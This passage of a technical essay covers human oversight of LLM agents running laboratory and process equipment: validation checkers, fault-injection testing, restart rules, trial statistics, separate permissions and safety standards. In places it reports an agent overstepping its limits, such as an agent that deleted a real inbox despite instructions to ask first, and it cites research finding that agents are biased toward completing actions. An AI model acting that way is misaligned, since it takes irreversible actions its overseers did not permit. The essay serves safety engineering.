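After corrections, both GPT models reached 100% at every size. The small open Llama model often proposed a route that had already failed, despite instructions not to. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

Much of the result is due to the checker, without which GPT-4o would have acted on a forbidden route for four of the 20 largest machines. The routes were short, averaging under three steps even in the largest machines. An ordinary search algorithm would find the shortest valid route every time in a fraction of a millisecond, while GPT-4o took about three to four seconds and often produced a slightly longer route than necessary.

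A language model would be more useful for working out which state the plant is in. If the agent treats a half-full tank as empty, even a valid route can cause an overflow. However, this test gave the model the starting state, and its machines were abstract graphs that did not represent a plant.

In a separate test on real hardware, Vyas and Mercangöz had a model keep two small heaters at a set average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running while the model revised its plan, so new readings differed from its predictions and led to more revisions. The average error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with an ordinary controller. The example vessel would warm by about 4 °C in 34 seconds if its heater were stuck on, which is another reason to stabilize the equipment before planning.

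*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated plant that pumps liquids from three tanks into a fourth. One pipe is clogged, and the right response is to raise the pump's power. The agent's proposals first run in a digital twin, and a script checks the outcome. The team described the plant to the models in three ways and counted how many of 15 expected valve and pump actions each model got right.

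| Description of the plant | GPT-4o, correct actions | GPT-4o, corrections needed | GPT-4o mini, correct actions | GPT-4o mini, corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| State machine and piping diagram | 14 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Simulation code | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

With GPT-4o, plain text also used about a fifth as many tokens as the code. Most of the errors were failures to adjust the pump. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

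The "real" plant was also a simulation, and it took its fault settings from the same configuration file as the twin. The twin therefore probably modeled the clog correctly from the start. In a real plant, someone would have to estimate how badly the pipe was blocked, and the twin's prediction would be only as good as that estimate. Pumping harder also leaves the clog in place, and in a fully blocked line it would only raise the pressure.

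The two published versions of the framework differ on what happens when the agent runs out of attempts. In the paper's text, a safety system takes over and can shut the plant down or call for manual intervention. In the pseudocode, the last proposal goes to the plant even though it has failed validation. That does no damage in a simulation, but on a real plant it would defeat the purpose of the checks. Anyone reviewing such a system should deliberately make every attempt fail and see what reaches the equipment.

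### Which faults allow an automatic restart

*La Agente Óptima* gives a rule for restarting its flow-chemistry robot after a crash. The robot's software handles the device errors it recognizes, so the rule applies only to unexpected faults. The robot restarts automatically unless the fault would recur identically, as with a configuration error, an impossible recipe or a programming fault. If the same fault happens twice in a row, the robot waits for a person.

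To decide whether two faults are the same, the software compares the type of error and the device or parameter that caused it. It ignores the error message because the volumes and times in it change on every run. The software also saves the count to disk, so restarting the server doesn't give the robot more attempts.

The rule treats an unfamiliar fault as temporary by default. That may suit a robot that handles 0.65 mL of liquid at a time. For the heated vessel, the default should be the opposite, with automatic restarts only after faults that an engineer has listed as harmless.

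The team tested this logic on a mocked-up platform and in a dry run. Their five-day campaign used real hardware, and its transcript shows how an agent can misread a configuration error. The first experiment failed because the NMR instrument rejected a measurement time of 1.64 seconds. An old monitoring program then queued a duplicate run with the same setting before the agent could stop it. The agent stopped the campaign and had the setting changed to 1.6 seconds, which the error message listed as valid.

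The operator then noticed that the instrument was set to measure hydrogen, while the product's signal would come from fluorine. With the fluorine setting, 1.64 seconds was correct. The disappearance of an error message is weak evidence that its cause is gone. The agent's first fix would have removed the message but left the instrument measuring hydrogen, so the campaign would probably have recorded false zero yields.

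On another platform, which measures droplet shape, the agent proposed retrying a failed measurement up to twice and recording it as missing if the retries also failed. All five later experiments worked the first time, so the retry rule was never used on the real equipment.

### Restarting the vessel

Restarting is itself hazardous, and the tower at Texas City overflowed during a restart. Before anything moves, someone should confirm the safe state by measurement. For the example vessel, a current meter, not the software's own record, should show that the heater is drawing no power. Both probes should agree, the weight should be steady and water should be flowing through the jacket.

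Next, a person has to fix the cause. An overheated motor will often start again after it cools, even if the cause is still there. If a stiff bearing caused the overload, the motor will stop again in the middle of the next dose.

A person should reset an emergency stop at the equipment, where they can see problems such as a puddle or a loose tube. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a person to do this deliberately at the device that gave the stop command. The reset must not restart the machine, only allow a separate start command to do so.

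The functions can then come back in an order that gives each one the protection it needs:

1. Sensors, logging and trips
2. Cooling
3. The stirrer, slowly, once the liquid is cool enough to mix safely
4. Temperature control
5. The reagent pump, and the agent's permission to use it

The liquid can overheat when heating resumes after a hold. Many temperature controllers add up past errors so that they can remove a small, persistent gap between the measured temperature and the target. If such a controller stayed active while the heater was off, it kept adding up errors throughout the hold and may run the heater at full power well after the liquid reaches 80 °C. The operator can avoid this by clearing the stored error, setting the target to the current temperature and raising it gradually. The agent should also start from fresh readings, with its old queue of commands deleted.

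The last precaution is to limit retries with a counter that the agent can't change. The equipment may also have its own limit. Large electric motors, for instance, can commonly take only two starts in a row from cold, or one when already hot, because the starting current heats the windings.

*La Agente Óptima* counts only consecutive failures, which can miss an intermittent fault because a successful run resets the count. If a fault makes one run in five fail at random, two failures in a row take 30 runs to appear on average, and about six of those runs will have failed. A second limit, such as three failures in any ten runs, would usually stop the equipment sooner.

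## Testing the system and deciding how much to delegate

Any retry limit, trip, stop button or dose check that nobody has tested may not work when it is needed. The owner can also use the test results to decide what the agent may do alone.

### From simulation to an empty room

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, where rough models let engineers work quickly. They can then move to realistic equipment outside production, and only later run further tests in production. For the example vessel, this could mean six stages.

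| Stage | What runs | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent and its software, with a simulated vessel | Commands in the wrong order, missing limits |
| Dry run | Real devices, empty vessel, heater unplugged | Wrong wiring, mixed-up units, drivers that ignore their limits |
| Harmless materials | Water in place of the reagent | Leaks, slow sensors, dosing errors |
| Fault injection | Water again, with deliberate faults | Missed failures, slow stops |
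| Supervised operation | Real reagent, with a person at the stop button | Unexpected chemistry, bad decisions by the agent |
| Unattended operation | Real reagent, in short runs at first | Slow drift, questions that nobody answers |

Water doesn't generate heat as the reaction does, so a trial with water needs a separate heat source to test the cooling. A small immersion heater outside the agent's control could supply 110 watts at 80 °C and double its power for every 10 °C of warming, like the reaction in the time budget. The people running the trial could switch the heater off if the cooling failed, which they couldn't do with a real reaction.

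Success at one stage may not carry over to the next. Goldman (2026) reports a software example from Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue's agent had worked in a test inbox for weeks, but in the real inbox it deleted everything, despite instructions to pause and ask first, and Yue had to run to the computer. This is one anecdote, but it suggests two simple precautions. The software around the agent should enforce any requirement to ask first, and the supervisor should have a stop button within reach, including when working from home.

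### Faults to inject

The protections rarely activate in normal runs, so engineers have to trigger them deliberately to test them. Each test needs a safe way to cause the fault and a required response written down beforehand.

| Fault | How to cause it on the vessel | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck actuator | Shut a hand valve in the reagent line | Pump stops before the pressure limit, software reports failure, no second dose |
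| Frozen sensor | Make the software repeat one probe's last reading | Software notices that the probes disagree and turns the heater off |
| Lost network | Unplug the agent's computer just after it sends the dose command | Vessel gets at most one dose, and the pump stays off until the software has read the weight |
| Stale state | Pause the job, add 20 mL of water by hand, then resume | Software notices the extra weight and refuses the old plan |
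| Revoked permission | Withdraw it halfway through the dose | Equipment takes the approved exit, and queued commands never run |
| Two faults at once | Freeze the controller's probe and shut off the cooling water | The separate trip still acts |

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. Losing the network before the dose command does no harm, but losing it just afterwards could lead to a double dose, so engineers should vary when each fault occurs. They should also keep any mention of the test out of the agent's instructions and include plenty of runs with no fault to count false alarms.

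Testing every combination takes too long. The five single faults in the table form ten pairs, and testing each pair at five points in the job takes 50 tests before any repeats. The most useful pairs to test are those in which one fault disables the protection against the other, such as welded contacts in a trip switch and a heater stuck on.

Engineers can test some dangerous faults in a milder form. For example, they can lower a temperature trip point from 95 to 45 °C and heat plain water past it, which tests the whole chain at a harmless temperature. Afterwards they have to restore the real setting and confirm it.

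### What to count

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends that laboratories report tests of rejected commands, conflicting actions, stale state and revoked access separately from the task completion rate. An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 20 of 1,000 doses fail and the outcome check catches only ten of them. If the check never rejects a good dose, 99% of its verdicts are right, but it accepts half of the failed doses.

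| Measure | What to count | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts | Failed actions that the check passed | All failed actions |
| Missed side effects | Planted side effects that raised no alarm | All planted side effects |
| Time to safe state | Seconds from the fault until measurements confirm the safe state | The time budget for that hazard |
| Failed recoveries | Recoveries that ended in a shutdown or a spoiled sample | All attempted recoveries |
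| Human interventions | Messages, approvals and physical help | Runs, or hours of operation |

In tests of how long equipment takes to reach a safe state, the slowest result matters most. If 19 stops take 20 seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is 49 seconds, which looks harmless.

The essay also recommends that laboratories publish all their trials, including excluded ones, and report how much human help each involved. Xu and colleagues propose separate counts for completed actions, valid experiments, overall campaign progress and confirmed scientific claims. A robot can get faster at moving plates without producing more valid experiments.

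### What a run of successes can prove

If a system succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, it has a probability pⁿ of succeeding n times in a row. The data support, with 95% confidence, the success rate at which this probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

A system that works only 61% of the time would still succeed in all six trials of a test about once in every 20 tests.

When some trials fail, the calculation uses the binomial distribution. For 695 successes in 700, it finds the failure rate q at which five or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

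Σ C(700, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)^(700−k) = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to 5.

This gives q = 1.5%, so the trials support a success rate of at least 98.5%. The same method gives a bound for each main result from the hardware trials.

| Result | Successes | Success rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, induced faults blocked | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| QuEra, recoveries from induced faults | 695 of 700 | 98.5% |
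| QuEra, recoveries from spontaneous jumps | 43 of 43 | 93% |
| QuEra, failed recoveries not reported as successes | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| QuEra, tuning at a second wavelength | 1 of 1 | 5% |

In the last row, the agent worked out settings for a new laser wavelength in one unattended night, and the settings passed every acceptance test. This is notable, but we can't tell from one success how often the agent would repeat it.

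An owner can also use the formulas to decide how many trials to run.

| Success rate to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The table also applies to stopping times. If 59 emergency stops all finish within 40 seconds, the owner can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar stops will finish that quickly.

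All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble future use. The five failed recoveries at QuEra shared one cause, a condition of the test rig, so they may amount to a single event. Failures could be much more frequent in a laboratory where that condition is always present, and might not occur at all where it is absent. Carnegie Mellon tested six faults, apparently once each, so the 61% applies only if those six are a fair sample of the faults that will occur in the laboratory.

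CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different responses. One successful test is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and changing the model or its instructions can make earlier test results irrelevant.

Repeating tests of known faults provides little evidence about unknown ones. QuEra tested seven kinds of disturbance 100 times each, and noze reports that the test used the same randomized set of disturbances as the controller's development. If 2% of the disturbances in normal use were of an eighth kind that the controller couldn't handle, even 7,000 more trials of the original seven would not reveal it.

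Unplanned faults are more informative. During supervised operation, the owner can log the type of every fault and estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of faults. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate. If a laboratory logs 60 faults and nine types have occurred exactly once, the chance is about 15%. The 43 spontaneous laser jumps can't be used this way because they are all of one type.

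With a figure as high as 15%, the owner should be reluctant to leave the equipment unattended unless it goes to a safe state whenever the software doesn't recognize a fault. Engineers can test this by sending the software fault codes that don't exist and combinations of readings that make no sense.

### Six separate permissions

An owner can let an agent take some actions on its own and supervise others. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* treats permission to judge a measurement, permission to use up a fresh plate and permission to change an experimental parameter as separate. Owners can separate permissions for other actions in the same way.

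| Permission | What it could allow on the vessel | Main risk | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Read the temperature and weight | Missed events once people stop looking | Separate alarms stay on |
| Stop | Trigger one of the approved exits | A ruined run | Engineers have tested the exit in every phase |
| Retry | Top up the dose once, to a target weight | An overdose | The agent can't change the retry counter |
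| Consume material | Use up to 100 mL of reagent | No reagent left for later work | The driver enforces the budget |
| Change the experiment | Choose a target between 70 and 80 °C | An answer to a different question | A scientist approves the range first |
| Restart | Resume after a hold | The fault is still there | Only after faults on an approved list |

Each permission needs its own evidence. If an agent has detected 59 leaks out of 59, there is some reason to trust it to monitor the vessel, but those trials don't test whether it can restart the vessel safely. Even monitoring can do harm. A command labelled "read" may use up some of the sample or expose it to damaging light, so the owner should classify commands by their physical effect.

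These permissions can differ between systems. The University of Washington's qPCR agent asks before stopping a run, while the Carnegie Mellon agent discarded a plate without asking. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that the published account of the Carnegie Mellon trial doesn't specify which parameters the agent could vary, how much material it could use, or when it would have had to ask a person.

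The two designs also differ in what happens after a mistake. If the Washington agent asks at the wrong moment, the researcher can say no and the run continues, but once the Carnegie Mellon agent has discarded a plate, nobody can check whether it was right. A laboratory could keep most of the speed by letting the agent set rejected plates aside and use a limited number of spares, while a person decides what to throw away. This takes some storage space and works only for samples that don't spoil.

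The essay also argues for comparing the agent with the laboratory's current workflow, including its errors, delays and 4 a.m. plate changes. A tired researcher can also discard the wrong plate. Where practical, the laboratory should run the same fault tests on its existing procedure, because an agent with a 3% error rate could be better or worse than that procedure.

### Waiting all night or approving by reflex

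If an agent must ask for confirmation, someone has to be available to give it. At QuEra, nobody answered overnight, so some experiments sat idle while Claude waited. noze regards these pauses as a real trade-off that nobody should rush to fix.

An agent running experiments overnight can lose most of the night if it stops to ask a question and nobody is there to answer. If there is time for 48 experiments and the agent asks before 5% of them, it will finish only about 17 on average before the first unanswered question. If the owner approves more kinds of action in advance and the rate falls to 1%, the average rises to about 38. The agent could also ask its questions before people go home, or do harmless work while it waits. Any equipment it pauses must be in a safe state that lasts until morning.

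An owner cannot count on caution like Claude's. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) argues that language-model agents are strongly biased towards completing actions, and proposes giving them an explicit option to quit. The tests should include jobs where the right response is to stop, such as dosing from an unlabelled bottle.

An agent can also request approval too often. If it sends 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the approver needs almost seven hours. Most people would start approving requests after a glance. If the owner approves 190 routine requests in advance, checking the other ten takes 20 minutes, but this helps only if the dangerous requests are among those ten.

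*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that an approval means little unless the person sees the right evidence, has enough time to study it, knows the other options and is free to say no. The owner can test this by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong request, such as a 500 mL dose, and counting how often people refuse it. The software must block the planted request even if someone approves it, and staff should know that such tests happen.

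### What the government guidance asks for

In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety and ask owners to involve operators and engineers in critical decisions. Where AI changes control logic directly, they suggest adding points at which a person intervenes. A safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger the intervention. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

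They also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. The plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and the owner should decide how poor performance must get before it does. Emergency procedures should cover AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. For the vessel, the owner might decide that a single false accept switches the job back to a fixed recipe until someone finds the cause.

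Falling back to manual control works only if people can still run the equipment. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode their ability to do so. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensor data or their own observations.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. Its detailed monitoring example covers a maintenance system that can only read plant data, which is much easier to supervise than an agent that writes setpoints. For faults too fast for human review, such as the stuck heater, its advice on fail-safe design matters more than its advice on human decisions.

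NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's announcement of the guidance, also recommends adding AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. For example, an owner doesn't need an agent if a timer and a thermostat can do the job.

### Standards for AI and robots in 2026

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and the process-industry standard IEC 61511 builds on it. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

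The new edition sorts AI software into classes. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, treats them differently.

| Class | Roughly what it contains | Position in the draft scope |
|---|---|---|
| I | AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards | The standard applies |
| II | AI that also needs extra methods to show that it is safe | The standard applies, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
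| III | AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient | Mentioned only for the hardware that runs it |

A large language model that decided when to trip a process would probably fall into class III today.

The extra requirements for class II are still in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part of TS 22440, says it will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that helps design safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series is complete, designers can use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

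According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a software change to check that everything still works. It will also set levels of independence for the people who carry out safety assurance. An agent that writes both a control program and its tests would fit that principle poorly.

Robot standards have moved faster. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was substantially revised in 2025, and the United States adopted it as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. In September 2026, Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported the release of ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, which sets out what users must do to run industrial mobile robots safely from day to day. These are safety standards, so complying with them doesn't show that an agent has chosen the right bottle.

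### Should a model perform a safety function?

One argument for using AI in safety functions is that it can detect hazards that simple sensors miss. A camera with a learned model can often recognize a person lying in a robot's path, which a temperature switch can't do. Many laboratory benches have no automatic protection against such hazards, so even an imperfect model might reduce the risk. CISA and its partners acknowledge that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state. They specifically name language models in their warning against letting AI make safety decisions.

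European law doesn't rule out learned safety components, but from 20 January 2027 the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess those whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

The main argument against relying on a model here is that its reliability is hard to demonstrate. Engineers know how a switch or relay fails, so they can combine its failure rate with regular tests to estimate how often a trip will fail. A model's errors come largely from unfamiliar inputs, which component failure rates don't cover. Supporting a level 3 claim by testing alone would require the model to handle about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure, and the next update could invalidate the result. Language models can also invent plausible but false information, and Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

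The case against relying on a model to protect people from a hazard is much stronger for language models than for small perception models. Whether to rely on a small perception model depends on what other protections are in place. One useful arrangement is to let the model add stops but never prevent or cancel one. If a fixed trip misses 1% of overheats and a camera model that recognizes steam catches 80% of overheats, together they would miss only 0.2%, provided their misses are independent.

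This arrangement causes extra false trips. If the model checks one image per second and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will stop the vessel almost nine times a day, and someone will soon switch it off. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would help, although the model tends to repeat the same error on consecutive images. The arrangement also assumes that stopping is safe. A robot that is lifting a patient needs a planned way to end the lift, and a false alarm could trigger it at a bad moment.
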